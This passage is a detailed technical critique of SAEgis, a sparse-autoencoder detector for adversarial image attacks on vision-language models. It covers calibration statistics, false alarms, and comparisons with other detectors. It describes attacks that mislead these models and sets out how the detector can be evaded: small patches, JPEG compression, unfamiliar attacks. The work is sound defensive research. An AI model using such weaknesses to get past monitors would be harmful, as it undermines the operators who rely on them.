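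The score also depends on image size, because the formula does not divide by the total number of tokens. If a latent is active on a tenth of the tokens, the formula multiplies its peak by 3.3 in a 256-token image and by 4.6 in a 1,024-token image. The clean and attacked images therefore need to be similar in size, or the ranking will partly reflect the size difference.

The relevance of a latent is the difference between its average scores on the 100 attacked images and the 800 clean ones:

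rᵢ = mean of sᵢ(x) over attacked images − mean of sᵢ(x) over clean images

SAEgis keeps the 256 latents with the highest rᵢ, which is less than 1% of the total. Wang and colleagues prefer this to a trained classifier because a classifier would need additional optimisation and scale poorly with the number of latents. The extra computation is a weak argument, since a linear classifier needs only one weight per latent and the SAE already has 134 million weights. Overfitting is a better argument, because with 32,768 inputs and only 900 images, an unconstrained linear classifier could probably fit any labels perfectly, including random ones. The difference of means treats each latent separately, so it can't adjust their weights jointly to fit the labels.

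Chance can still influence the ranking. Suppose attacks had no effect on any latent. The difference between an average over 100 images and an average over 800 would vary anyway, with a standard error of about 0.11 times the latent's standard deviation. If these differences are roughly normal, the top 256 of 32,768 would be more than 2.4 standard errors above zero. The procedure returns 256 latents whether or not attacks affect any of them, so only a test on new images can show that they are relevant. With ten attacked images instead of 100, the standard error triples. Latents whose scores vary widely are the most likely to reach the top by chance, since rᵢ does not adjust for their spread.

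Pairing each attacked image with its original would reduce this noise. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) also selects the latents with the largest shifts, but it compares a clean language model with a backdoored copy on identical prompts. An equivalent for images would subtract the original's score from the attacked version's score, which removes much of the variation caused by image content.

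SAEgis also keeps only latents whose scores rise under attack. A TopK SAE has a fixed number of active latents, so an attack that activates some must deactivate others. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, rank the latents of language-model SAEs by the absolute difference between groups, which finds both latents that rise and latents that fall. SAEgis could not do the same without changing its next step, which adds up activity and so cannot count inactivity as evidence.

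Wang and colleagues chose 256 latents after preliminary experiments in which recall became stable only with 128 or more. They conclude that attacks show up in many latents jointly. They ran these experiments on attacked medical images, but their data splits include attacked images only for choosing latents and for the final tests. They therefore probably chose both the layers and the number of latents using images that also appear in their results.

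### From a count to a verdict

To classify a new image, SAEgis computes its activation count:

N(x) = (1/|T|) Σₜ Σᵢ 1( aᵢₜ(x) > 0 )

The sums run over the image tokens T and the 256 selected latents, and the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the latent is active on that token and 0 otherwise. N(x) is the average number of selected latents active per image token. Dividing by |T| makes images of different sizes comparable.

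The ranking depends on how strongly a latent responds, but the count does not. A latent that is active on every token of every image, but more strongly on attacked ones, can therefore rank near the top and still add the same amount to every count. It takes up one of the 256 places without helping to distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

The threshold comes from the counts of the 100 clean calibration images:

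τ = the (1 − α) quantile of N(x) over the clean calibration images

Wang and colleagues set α, the target false positive rate, to 0.02. The threshold τ is then the 98th percentile of N(x) over the 100 calibration images, two of which fall above it, and SAEgis flags a new image if N(x) > τ. They calibrate only on clean images because nobody knows in advance which attacks a deployed system will face. The calibration images need to be separate from the 800 used for the ranking. The ranking favours latents that happened to be rarely active on those 800, so reusing those images would make the counts, and therefore the threshold, too low.

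The combined detector selects 256 latents at each of its layers, computes a count N_ℓ(x) for each layer ℓ in the set L, and averages them:

N̄(x) = (1/|L|) Σ N_ℓ(x), summed over the layers in L

It then sets a threshold on N̄(x) in the same way. Wang and colleagues reason that fine pixel noise mainly disturbs early layers, while an attack on the image's meaning shows up more clearly in deeper ones, so a detector that uses only one layer will miss some attacks.

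A plain average works best if the counts vary by similar amounts at each layer. Suppose clean images have a mean count of 1 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and a mean count of 12 at another, with a standard deviation of 3. An attack that raises the first count from 1 to 3 moves it by ten standard deviations. If the second count stays at 12, the average rises from 6.5 to 7.5, which is only about two-thirds of its standard deviation if the counts are independent. Dividing each count by its standard deviation on clean images before averaging would avoid this and still require no attacked images.

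### A worked example

In a small example, an SAE has four latents, two of which are active on each token, and each image has four tokens. The detector keeps two latents, chosen using one clean image and one attacked image.

| Latent | Clean image | Score | Attacked image | Score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | peak 0.5, 1 token | 0.35 | peak 0.8, 3 tokens | 1.11 | +0.76 |
| B | inactive | 0 | peak 0.6, 1 token | 0.42 | +0.42 |
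| C | peak 2.0, 4 tokens | 3.22 | peak 2.5, 4 tokens | 4.02 | +0.80 |
| D | peak 1.0, 3 tokens | 1.39 | inactive | 0 | −1.39 |

The detector keeps latents C and A. On five clean calibration images, C is active on every token, and A is active on 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2 tokens. The average number of active latents per token is therefore 1, 1, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.5. For a target false positive rate of 20%, the threshold is 1.25, because one of the five images exceeds it.

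On a new image, latent C is active on all four tokens and latent A is active on three, with activations of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2. The image's count is (4 + 3)/4 = 1.75, so the detector flags it as attacked. This result depends entirely on A, because C added 1 to every image's count, clean or attacked, despite ranking first. Latent D changed the most between the two original images, but the detector excluded it because it changed in the wrong direction.

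### Other ways to classify the latents

Other classifiers could replace the count and would need different data.

| Method | Images needed after SAE training | Main weakness | Use on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of selected latents | Clean and attacked | Other attacks may activate other latents | SAEgis |
| Logistic regression | Clean and attacked, preferably more of both | Can learn accidental differences between the groups | Not tried in SAEgis; used elsewhere on text |
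| One-class model | Clean only | Flags harmless but unusual images | SAEgis team tried reconstruction error without success |
| Total L0 with a ReLU SAE | Clean only | Some attacks barely change it | Measured in image classifiers, but not built into a detector |

Logistic regression computes the probability of an attack as 1/(1 + exp(−(w·z + b))), where z contains one number per latent for the whole image, and training sets the weights w and the offset b. It can give D a negative weight and C a weight near zero, which corrects both faults in the worked example. But it must estimate all the weights from labelled examples. Kantamneni and colleagues make this easier by first selecting up to 128 latents by difference of means, then training with an L1 penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. A similar detector for images that used the latents SAEgis already selects would have only 257 parameters,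 so it would be practical even if the SAE had many more latents.

Their experiments on language models also show how such a classifier can go wrong. One task was to recognise whether an English sentence contained the phrase "living room". The eight latents with the largest differences included one for mentions of living rooms, but also one for objects and materials related to scientific experiments. On translated sentences, using only the latent that another language model ranked most relevant gave an AUC 0.024 higher than using all eight. (AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.) An attack detector could similarly learn to associate dogs with attacks if the attacked training images happened to contain more dogs.

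In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied logistic regression to a security task closer to this one. They classified text, including jailbreak prompts, which are written to make a language model ignore its safety rules. They summed each latent's activations over all tokens and replaced the total with 1 if it exceeded 1, and with 0 otherwise. This matched their best results from keeping only each token's strongest latents. Activation strength may therefore matter less than expected, which fits the SAEgis count. However, their method also discards the number of tokens on which a latent is active, which SAEgis keeps by counting token by token.

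A one-class model learns what clean latents look like and flags whatever differs. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built one for image classifiers, called SAID. They trained TopK SAEs at several layers and stored the average code μ of the training images in each class. For a new image, SAID computes the cosine similarity between its code z and the average for the class that the classifier predicts:

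s(x) = z·μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

SAID averages the cosine similarity over the layers and flags the image if the average is too low. Cosine similarity has the same range at every layer, so SAID avoids the most obvious form of the scale problem described above. Weighting the layers equally also performed well compared with several other weightings.

Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, compare profiles instead. They take the latents with the highest average activation in the predicted class, about 15% of the total, and rescale both the image's activations and the class averages on these latents so that each set sums to 1. This gives two distributions, P for the image and Q for the class. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

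D(P‖Q) = Σ Pᵢ ln( Pᵢ / Qᵢ )

It is zero if the image divides its activation among the latents in the same proportions as the class average, and grows as the proportions diverge.

Both teams tested their detectors on images from unfamiliar sources, not on adversarial attacks. With a vision transformer and a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, SAID also accepted an average of 26% of the unfamiliar ones across eight datasets. Oh and colleagues report 41% on a different set of five datasets. SAID did especially well at its intended task on handwritten digits, flagging 96.5% of them. In an attack detector, these would be false alarms, since nobody had perturbed the digits.

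Using either method on a VLM would also require a substitute for the predicted class, because a VLM that writes free text doesn't predict one. Comparing each image with a single average over all clean images would be simple but crude, because clean images vary widely. For an image classifier, the predicted class might help to expose an attack. If a perturbation changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the detector compares the image with the average for clean dog images, while the early layers may still represent mostly a cat. But Oh and colleagues found that unfamiliar images partly activate the main latents of whatever class the network assigns them to, and a targeted attack may activate them more strongly.

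The simplest method is to count all active latents (L0). It needs one number per layer and a threshold set from clean images, but it requires an SAE that lets L0 vary, such as a ReLU SAE. Oh and colleagues chose TopK because an SAE with an L1 penalty may respond to an unfamiliar image with weak activity across many latents, which blurs the profile they want to compare. A detector based on L0 would use that widespread activity to flag the image.

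Gorton and Lewis did not build a detector, but their measurements allow a rough estimate of how well one would perform. At the last stage of their classifier, L0 separates PGD images from clean ones but is useless against FGSM. At stage 1, a threshold that flags 2% of clean images would catch about 17% of FGSM images and 9% of PGD images, if L0 is normally distributed. The method is appealing because it needs no examples of attacks, but an operator would still need to know which layer suits which attack. L0 may also rise simply because an image is crowded.

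### How far to trust the threshold

Wang and colleagues write that their procedure ensures that at most a share α of clean images is falsely flagged. This is true by construction for the 100 calibration images. It holds only approximately for new images, and only if they come from the same distribution as the calibration images.

Even under that assumption, 100 images leave considerable uncertainty. For any clean image, let p be the share of all clean images that have a higher count. If ties are rare, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 for a randomly chosen image. The threshold is the third-highest count among the calibration images, so the true false positive rate is the third-smallest of their 100 values of p. These values divide the line from 0 to 1 into 101 gaps, each 1/101 long on average, and three gaps lie below the third-smallest value. The expected false positive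 rate is therefore 3/101, or 2.97%, about one and a half times the target.

The distribution of the true rate is Beta(3, 98), whose density is proportional to p²(1 − p)⁹⁷. Its central 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 7.0%. The true rate has a 68% chance of exceeding the 2% target and a 12% chance of exceeding 5%. At the target rate, 100,000 clean images would produce an average of 2,000 false alarms, but the ends of the interval correspond to about 620 and 7,040.

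More calibration images narrow the interval:

| Calibration images | Number above the threshold | Expected false positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 2.97% | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 2.10% | 1.3% to 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.01% | 1.7% to 2.3% |

Using the second-highest of the 100 counts as the threshold, instead of the third-highest, lowers the expected rate to 2/101, or 1.98%. This correction is routine in conformal prediction, a family of methods that derive error guarantees from a calibration set. The guarantee holds on average across calibration sets, and any one set still has a 40% chance of giving a true rate above 2%. To be 95% confident of staying below 2%, an operator needs at least 149 clean images and must use the highest count among them as the threshold. That would lower recall somewhat, because an attacked image would be flagged only if its count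 exceeded the highest clean count.

These calculations hold only if new images resemble the calibration set. In one test, Wang and colleagues chose latents and set the threshold on everyday photographs, then ran the single-layer detector on medical images. Its precision of 69.1% and recall of 92% imply that it flagged 41 of the 100 clean images. That is far outside the interval for sampling error, and calibrating on 10,000 everyday photographs would not have fixed the problem.

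An operator can recalibrate the detector for a new image source using clean images from that source, without collecting any attacks, but it is hard to be sure the images are clean. Suppose the operator takes 100 images from live traffic, and five of them are attacked and have the five highest counts. If the threshold is set at the third-highest count, it is the median of the attacked images' counts, so about half of similar attacks would pass.

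## How well it detects, and when it fails

Wang and colleagues tested SAEgis on three image collections: NIPS17, from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks; LLaVA, which contains everyday photographs; and Medical, which contains medical images. They perturbed each collection with three attacks and ran every test on 100 clean and 100 attacked images. When the latents were chosen on the same collection and attack as the test, the three-layer detector had an average F1 of 97.3%. The average fell to 94.4% when the latents were chosen on a different collection, but choosing them on a different attack made almost no difference.

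The detector has two weaknesses that the averages don't show. The single-layer version misses most images perturbed by an unfamiliar attack, and both versions sometimes have false alarm rates far above the 2% target on unfamiliar kinds of images.

### The three attacks

All three attacks compute the perturbation on surrogate models and limit how far any colour value can move. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) summarises the two techniques that SSA-CWA combines. The Spectrum Simulation Attack transforms the image's frequency spectrum during the search. The Common Weakness Attack looks for perturbations in flat regions of the surrogates' loss, where small differences between models matter less. In the Bard experiments in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, SSA-CWA had no target and pushed the image's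 features away from the original's.

Li and colleagues' M-Attack steers an image towards a chosen target image. At each step, it crops a random region covering between half and all of the perturbed image, enlarges the crop to full size, and moves its CLIP features closer to those of the target. They report success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They found that the overlapping crops build up recognisable detail in the centre of the image, whereas failed examples from earlier attacks, including SSA-CWA, had almost uniform perturbations.

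FOA-Attack also uses a target image. Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*, match the perturbed image to the target using both a summary vector for the whole image and the features of individual patches. They group the patch features into three or five clusters and pair the clusters across the two images to minimize the total mismatch.

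M-Attack and FOA-Attack are therefore closely related. Wang and colleagues measured transfer only from SSA-CWA to these two, so their cross-attack results cover two tests of one substantial change in method. They did not report transfer in the reverse direction.

### Average results

| Test | Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Implied false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images, same attack | Single layer | 98.1% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 1.7% |
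| Same images, same attack | Three layers | 97.7% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 2.2% |
| Cross-domain | Single layer | 93.3% | 85.3% | 88.4% | 7.5% |
| Cross-domain | Three layers | 93.1% | 96.2% | 94.4% | 7.8% |
| Cross-attack | Single layer | 95.2% | 40.7% | 56.0% | 2.0% |
| Cross-attack | Three layers | 98.6% | 95.8% | 97.2% | 1.3% |

The cross-attack rows average six tests and are most fairly compared with the six tests that used latents chosen directly on M-Attack or FOA-Attack. The three-layer detector had an F1 of 97.0% on those tests, so choosing latents on SSA-CWA instead did not lower its F1.

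Wang and colleagues do not report false positive rates, but their other figures determine them. Each test has as many clean images as attacked ones, so with precision P and recall R, the false positive rate is:

F = R × (1/P − 1)

For example, the 41 false alarms in the transfer from everyday photographs to medical images follow from 0.92 × (1/0.691 − 1) = 0.41. The number of false alarms must be a whole number, and whole numbers reproduce all the precision figures for SAEgis if the paper truncates them to one decimal place. The cross-attack tests provide a second check. They change only the attack, so the latents, threshold and clean images stay the same, and the number of false alarms should match the corresponding SSA-CWA test. It does for both versions of the detector on all three collections.

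According to the recovered rates, the extra layers raised average recall in the cross-domain tests from 85.3% to 96.2%, but false alarms stayed at 7% to 8% of clean images.

Results also vary between collections. When its latents were chosen using the same collection and attack as the test, the three-layer detector caught every attacked NIPS17 image and raised at most one false alarm per test. On medical images it caught 91 or 92 of 100, with two to five false alarms. Choosing latents on NIPS17 instead slightly raised F1 on the medical images, from 92.8–94.8% to 94.2–95.8%. That difference amounts to a few images per test and may be chance, but the results suggest that attacks on medical images are harder to detect whichever collection is used to choose the latents.

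### Why the layers differ

The cross-attack tests are the main evidence for combining layers. When latents were chosen using SSA-CWA, a detector using only the projection layer caught just 35% of NIPS17 images perturbed by M-Attack. One using only the first block of the vision encoder caught 91%, and the three-layer detector caught 99%. The results for FOA-Attack were almost the same, at 37%, 90% and 98%.

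The projection layer does contain a signal for M-Attack, since it caught 95% of the same kind of image when the latents were chosen on M-Attack. The two attacks evidently disturb different latents at that depth. Wang and colleagues compared the 256 latents chosen for each attack on NIPS17 and found that many were the same at the first vision block. In deeper layers, SSA-CWA shared fewer and fewer latents with the other two attacks, while M-Attack and FOA-Attack still shared most of theirs.

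They suggest that attacks resemble each other more in the fine texture they add, which early layers register, than in how they change the image's meaning, which deeper layers register. The attacks' designs fit this explanation. M-Attack adds detail from a target image to the picture. If Wang and colleagues ran SSA-CWA without a target, as in the Bard experiments, the two attacks would push the deeper activations in quite different directions.

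Wang and colleagues had picked the projection layer from nine candidates, but on medical images perturbed by an unfamiliar attack, it was the worst of the three they combined. They tested every combination of the three, with latents chosen on SSA-CWA and M-Attack as the test:

| Layers | Recall | False alarms among 100 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| First vision block | 83% | 2 |
| Eleventh vision block | 56% | 0 |
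| Projection | 30% | 1 |
| First and eleventh blocks | 79% | 1 |
| First block and projection | 90% | 3 |
| Eleventh block and projection | 88% | 2 |
| All three | 90% | 2 |

Averaging the two layers can catch attacked images that neither layer catches alone. The eleventh block caught 56 attacked images and the projection layer caught 30, so separately they caught at most 86 different images. The combined detector caught 88, including at least two that both single-layer detectors missed.

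This can happen because averaging cancels some of the ordinary variation between clean images. Suppose the counts are normally distributed and an attack raises the count at each of two layers by 1.8 standard deviations. A threshold that 2% of clean images exceed is about 2.05 standard deviations above the mean, so neither layer flags the image. If the two layers vary independently and equally on clean images, their average has a standard deviation only 0.71 times as large. The same attack then raises the average by about 2.5 of its standard deviations, which is above the 2.05 threshold.

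The evidence for using exactly three layers is weaker. Adding the eleventh block to the other two left recall at 90% and removed one false alarm. Adding it to the first block alone made the detector miss four more images.

### Latents shared between collections

The latents chosen on the three collections overlapped at the projection layer for every attack. Wang and colleagues regard this as evidence that the latents respond to something general about attacks.

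Random selection would not produce such an overlap. Two random sets of 256 latents from 32,768 share two on average, and three sets hardly ever share any. Even if nine-tenths of the latents were dead, two sets would share only 20 on average, and three sets would share between one and two.

Some of the overlap could come from the selection procedure rather than the attacks. The procedure favours latents whose scores vary widely, and these may be mostly the same in every collection. If all the selected latents came from the 1,000 most variable ones, two sets would share about 66 by chance. One could measure this effect by splitting each collection's clean images into two groups and running the selection as if one group had been attacked.

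Recall becomes unstable with fewer than 128 latents, and F1 falls when fewer attacked images are available for choosing the latents. At the projection layer, SAEgis reached an F1 of 80% on NIPS17 with ten attacked medical images, compared with 92.5% to 96.5% with 100.

Wang and colleagues call an F1 of 80% reasonably strong, but a detector could reach that score by catching every attack while flagging half of all clean images, or by missing a third of the attacks while never raising a false alarm. An operator would need to know the recall and the false positive rate separately before relying on ten examples.

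### False alarms on unfamiliar images

In the cross-domain tests, the latents and the threshold come from one collection and the test images from another. The table gives the number of false alarms among 100 clean images, first for the single-layer detector, then for the three-layer one.

| Latents and threshold from | Tested on | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | Medical | 16 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
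| LLaVA | Medical | 41 / 13 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 2 |
| Medical | NIPS17 | 1 / 3 | 2 / 19 | 5 / 22 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 0 / 2 | 8 / 10 | 12 / 16 |

The target was two false alarms per 100 images, but some excess is normal when the threshold is set on only 100 images. The threshold is the third-highest calibration count, so ten or more new images can exceed it only if at most two of the twelve highest counts among all 200 images come from calibration images. If the two sets did not differ, this would happen 1.7% of the time. Five or more false alarms would happen 22% of the time, so the five on medical images in the matched tests are unremarkable. For the three-layer detector, five of the twelve cross-domain results have ten or more false alarms, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

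The extra layers helped in some transfers and hurt in others. With SSA-CWA latents from LLaVA, they cut false alarms on medical images from 41 to 13. With FOA-Attack latents from medical images, they increased false alarms on NIPS17 from 5 to 22. Adding vision blocks can therefore make the detector less reliable across kinds of images, even though it helps across attacks.

Fine texture might explain the second result. If the medical images are smoother than ordinary photographs, a threshold set on them would be too low for photographs, at least in layers that respond to texture. That would also fit the near absence of false alarms in the opposite direction, from NIPS17 to Medical. But it does not explain the 13 and 41 false alarms from LLaVA to Medical, where clean medical images had unexpectedly high counts.

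### Three patterns of failure

Wang and colleagues plotted the activation counts in three of the worst cases, all at the projection layer. In the first, which used latents chosen on SSA-CWA and a threshold set on LLaVA, clean medical images activated more of the selected latents than clean LLaVA images did. Many of them exceeded the threshold, which produced the 41 false alarms. The second case also applied a LLaVA threshold to medical images, but with latents chosen on M-Attack. There the counts were lower, so the threshold was too high and the detector caught only 66% of attacked images.

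Both cases use the same two collections, so whether clean medical images trigger attack-relevant latents more or less often than photographs depends on which latents the detector monitors. An operator could not predict the direction of the shift from the images alone.

The third case is the transfer from SSA-CWA to M-Attack on NIPS17, where recall was 35%. Counts on the clean test images were similar to those on the calibration images, so the threshold was set correctly. But the attacked images had counts in the same range as the clean ones, so no threshold could separate them.

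Recalibrating the threshold on clean images from the new source is an obvious remedy for the first two patterns, but Wang and colleagues did not test it. It would probably work well in the transfer from Medical to NIPS17, where the three-layer detector caught all 100 FOA-Attack images but also raised 22 false alarms. The threshold might rise quite far before the detector missed any attacks. In the first pattern, any improvement would involve a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. A detector with both latents and threshold from medical images caught 88% of SSA-CWA attacks with one false alarm, which gives an idea of what is achievable at that layer.

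A new threshold would probably help less in the second pattern. The detector already raised one false alarm there, close to the target of two, so the threshold could drop past only one or two clean images. The number of the 34 missed attacks this would catch depends on the gaps between the highest counts for clean images. Latents chosen on medical images reached 79% recall, also with one false alarm, so the choice of latents may explain part of the shortfall.

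In the third pattern, recalibration would not help. The operator would need to use a different layer, or choose new latents using examples of the new attack.

### When attacks are rare

Half the images in every test were attacked, which makes precision look much better than it would in most services. If a share π of incoming images is attacked, precision is:

P = Rπ / (Rπ + F(1 − π))

The table compares a detector close to the average result without any transfer to the worst three-layer result, from Medical to NIPS17 under FOA-Attack.

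| Share of images attacked | Precision at 97% recall, 2% false positives | Precision at 100% recall, 22% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 33% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6% | 0.45% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.48% | 0.05% |

When one image in 1,000 is an attack, about 95% of alarms are false, even if the detector meets its target exactly. This matters less if the service sends flagged images to a slower second check, which would handle only 2.1% of the traffic and still receive 97% of the attacks. A service that refuses flagged images outright would turn away 20 legitimate images for each attack it stops.

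For half the alarms to be correct at the same attack rate, the false positive rate would have to be below 0.1%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms. Reaching that rate would also require a much higher threshold, and the published results do not include how many attacks would still exceed it.

### How precise the figures are

With 100 attacked images, a recall of 97% has a 95% confidence interval from 91.5% to 99.4%. Even detecting all 100 is compatible with a true recall as low as 96.4%. Two false alarms in 100 clean images are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.2% to 7.0%.

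The largest effects are well outside this uncertainty. The interval for 41 false alarms is 31% to 51%, and for 22 it is 14% to 31%. A recall of 35% has an interval of 26% to 45%, far below the three-layer detector's 99%. Differences of a few percentage points, such as those between the best combinations of layers, may fall within the uncertainty.

In the matched tests, the three-layer detector raised 20 false alarms in 900 checks of clean images, an average of 2.2%. But the agreement between the false-alarm counts suggests that Wang and colleagues used the same 100 clean images per collection for every attack. If so, the average is based on only 300 different clean images, and is less certain than it would be with 900. The intervals also treat the threshold and the choice of latents as fixed, although another 100 calibration images would have produced a different threshold, and another 100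 attacked images would have produced a somewhat different list of latents.

### Conditions without a test

All of these results come from one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A different vision encoder might spread a perturbation's effects differently across its layers, so the best layers to monitor could change. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) evaluated a different kind of detector on three image encoders and five attacks, so testing several models is feasible.

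All three attacks rely on surrogate models, so the detector was not tested on perturbations computed directly on Qwen2.5-VL's own weights. Wang and colleagues also did not test adversarial patches, which can change a small area of the image by any amount. They designed their latent scores with such local changes in mind, but the activation count averages over all image tokens and so dilutes them. For example, if clean images average one active selected latent per token and the threshold is 1.4, a patch that covers 4 of 256 tokens and raises the count there from 1 to 20 increases the image's average only to 1.3, so the detector misses it. A faint perturbation that adds an average of half an active latent per token raises the image's average to 1.5, so the detector flags it.

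An attacker can also write misleading words or instructions into an image, and the model may follow them. This text is plainly visible, so there is little reason to expect it to affect latents chosen for their response to faint pixel changes. No experiment with SAEgis has tested this.

The most important omission is a set of controls with harmless changes, such as random noise, resizing and compression. SAEgis might mistake these changes for attacks because it selects latents by comparing clean images with attacked ones. That comparison favours any latent that responds to a difference between the two groups, even if the difference isn't specific to attacks. This concern is an inference from the selection method, and no published result shows that SAEgis makes this mistake.

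A detector could appear to recognise attacks when it is responding to differences in how the images were prepared. Li and colleagues resize NIPS17 images to 224 by 224 pixels before perturbing them, and Jia and colleagues work at the same size. If the clean images in a detection test are not resized and saved in the same way, the attacked images will differ from them in sharpness and perhaps in size. Size changes the number of image tokens, which in Qwen2.5-VL is 64 for a 224-pixel square and 256 for a 448-pixel square.

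Detectors for other tasks have made this kind of mistake. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) describes a detector that compares an image with its original to tell whether a generative model has redrawn it. It separated redrawn images perfectly from ones with mild JPEG compression or slight resizing. But when the researchers cropped the edges off 25 ordinary images, it flagged every one as redrawn, because it had been measuring whether the content had moved.

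Sensitivity to noise is a particular risk for detectors that use a vision encoder's representations. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) detect attacks by comparing CLIP's representation of an image with captions such as "An image with noise". They cite earlier findings that ordinary noise also shifts CLIP's representations, and that more noise shifts them further. A simple version of their detector, which measured only how far an image's representation had shifted, had an AUC of 94% on FGSM, but only 66% on Carlini–Wagner and 67% on DeepFool, two attacks that search for the smallest perturbation that works. If SAEgis depends on a similar signal, it may also miss very small perturbations, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

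Compression could also weaken detection by removing the traces of an attack. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats restore some accuracy on attacked images, mainly by suppressing high-frequency content. The early vision blocks in SAEgis are supposed to respond to this content, so compression might hide an attack from the detector, which would be harmless only if it also disabled the attack. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (Kim, Kim and Woo, 2026) found such a loss of signal in a detector that smooths an image slightly and measures how much a deepfake classifier's output changes. That detector worked well on uncompressed inputs, but its signal collapsed at a JPEG quality of 70. Many websites recompress uploaded images, so an operator would need to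 know how much compression SAEgis can tolerate.

These controls require only altering clean images in each way and running them through the existing detector with the same threshold. A false positive rate near 2% on noisy, resized and compressed images would rule out the simplest alternative explanation for the results.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent replication. The nearest later work applies sparse latents to other problems. *FailSAE* (2026) uses them in a VLM's vision encoder to predict when the model will fail, and Karmacharya and colleagues use them to recognise images from unfamiliar sources. In August 2026, the Hugging Face page for *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* linked to no models or datasets. Unless the weights are available elsewhere, anyone repeating the tests will have to train the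 SAEs first.

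## Sparse latents against other detectors

An SAE computes its latents from the dense activation, so they cannot contain information about an attack that the activation lacks. Sparsity can only help by making the information easier to use, for example if a detector needs fewer attacked images or works better on unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues compared SAEgis with a simple detector on dense activations and with PIP, an earlier detector for VLMs. SAEgis did no better than the dense detector on familiar images. It did much better on unfamiliar kinds of images, but possibly because of the thresholds rather than the signals.

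### The dense baseline and PIP

The dense baseline reads the same layers as SAEgis without an SAE. It averages the activations of the clean images to get a reference vector μ₀, and those of the attacked images to get μ₁. It then classifies a new image by the cosine similarity of its activation h to each. The difference between the two similarities is a natural score:

s(h) = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₀)

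The three-layer version combines the similarity scores from the same three layers that SAEgis uses. This detector requires no training beyond computing the two averages.

In *PIP*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2024) instead use attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens. They ask the VLM an irrelevant question about every image, such as "Is there a clock?", ignore the answer, and record how strongly the first generated token attends to each image token. Their main model, a version of InstructBLIP, has 32 language-model layers and 32 image tokens, so keeping only the strongest attention weight for each layer and image token gives 1,024 numbers per image. They train a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups by the widest possible gap, on these numbers from 5,000 clean photographs and attacked copies of them.

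On new photographs from the same collection, COCO, PIP caught 96.5% of attacked images and flagged 1% of clean ones. Across four versions of InstructBLIP, it also caught 98% to 100% of the NIPS17 images perturbed for the Bard experiments, with a precision of 90% to 96%. Recall fell to 38% on fainter perturbations, when the perturbation limit was a quarter of the one used in training.

Zhang and colleagues attribute a 10% false positive rate in one COCO test to a change of attack method, but this cannot be the cause because false positives come from clean images. The results of that test are identical to those for ImageNet, so they may be a copying error. In every other test with a single question, the same detector flagged 1% of clean COCO images and 10% of clean ImageNet images, so the switch from COCO to ImageNet seems to have raised the rate. Requiring alarms on three different questions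 reduced the ImageNet rate to 5.7%.

The table gives the average F1 of each detector in Wang and colleagues' tests. PIP reads every layer of the language model.

| Detector | Same images, same attack | Cross-domain | Cross-attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, single layer | 93.0% | 75.1% | 50.8% |
| SAEgis, single layer | 93.7% | 88.4% | 56.0% |
| PIP | 95.0% | 79.4% | 89.3% |
| Dense, three layers | 98.0% | 82.2% | 98.0% |
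| SAEgis, three layers | 97.3% | 94.4% | 97.2% |

On familiar images, the dense and sparse detectors score less than a point apart. Wang and colleagues suggest that dense activations are more expressive and therefore do well where overfitting to one collection helps. On unfamiliar attacks, combining layers restored the dense detector's performance as fully as it restored SAEgis's, so that benefit does not depend on sparsity.

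The single-layer cross-attack averages combine opposite results. When both detectors were built on SSA-CWA and tested on M-Attack, the dense detector caught 4% of attacked NIPS17 images and SAEgis caught 35%. On medical images, the dense detector caught 88% and SAEgis only 30%. The 256 selected latents missed most of a signal that the dense activations contained for those medical images.

### A lost signal or a misplaced threshold

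SAEgis clearly beats the dense baseline only in the cross-domain tests. The table gives the number of false alarms among 100 clean images, calculated from precision and recall, first for the three-layer dense detector and then for three-layer SAEgis.

| Built on | Tested on | SSA-CWA | M-Attack | FOA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS17 | Medical | 8 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 4 / 1 |
| LLaVA | Medical | 67 / 13 | 48 / 3 | 43 / 2 |
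| Medical | NIPS17 | 20 / 3 | 77 / 19 | 78 / 22 |
| Medical | LLaVA | 25 / 2 | 95 / 10 | 96 / 16 |

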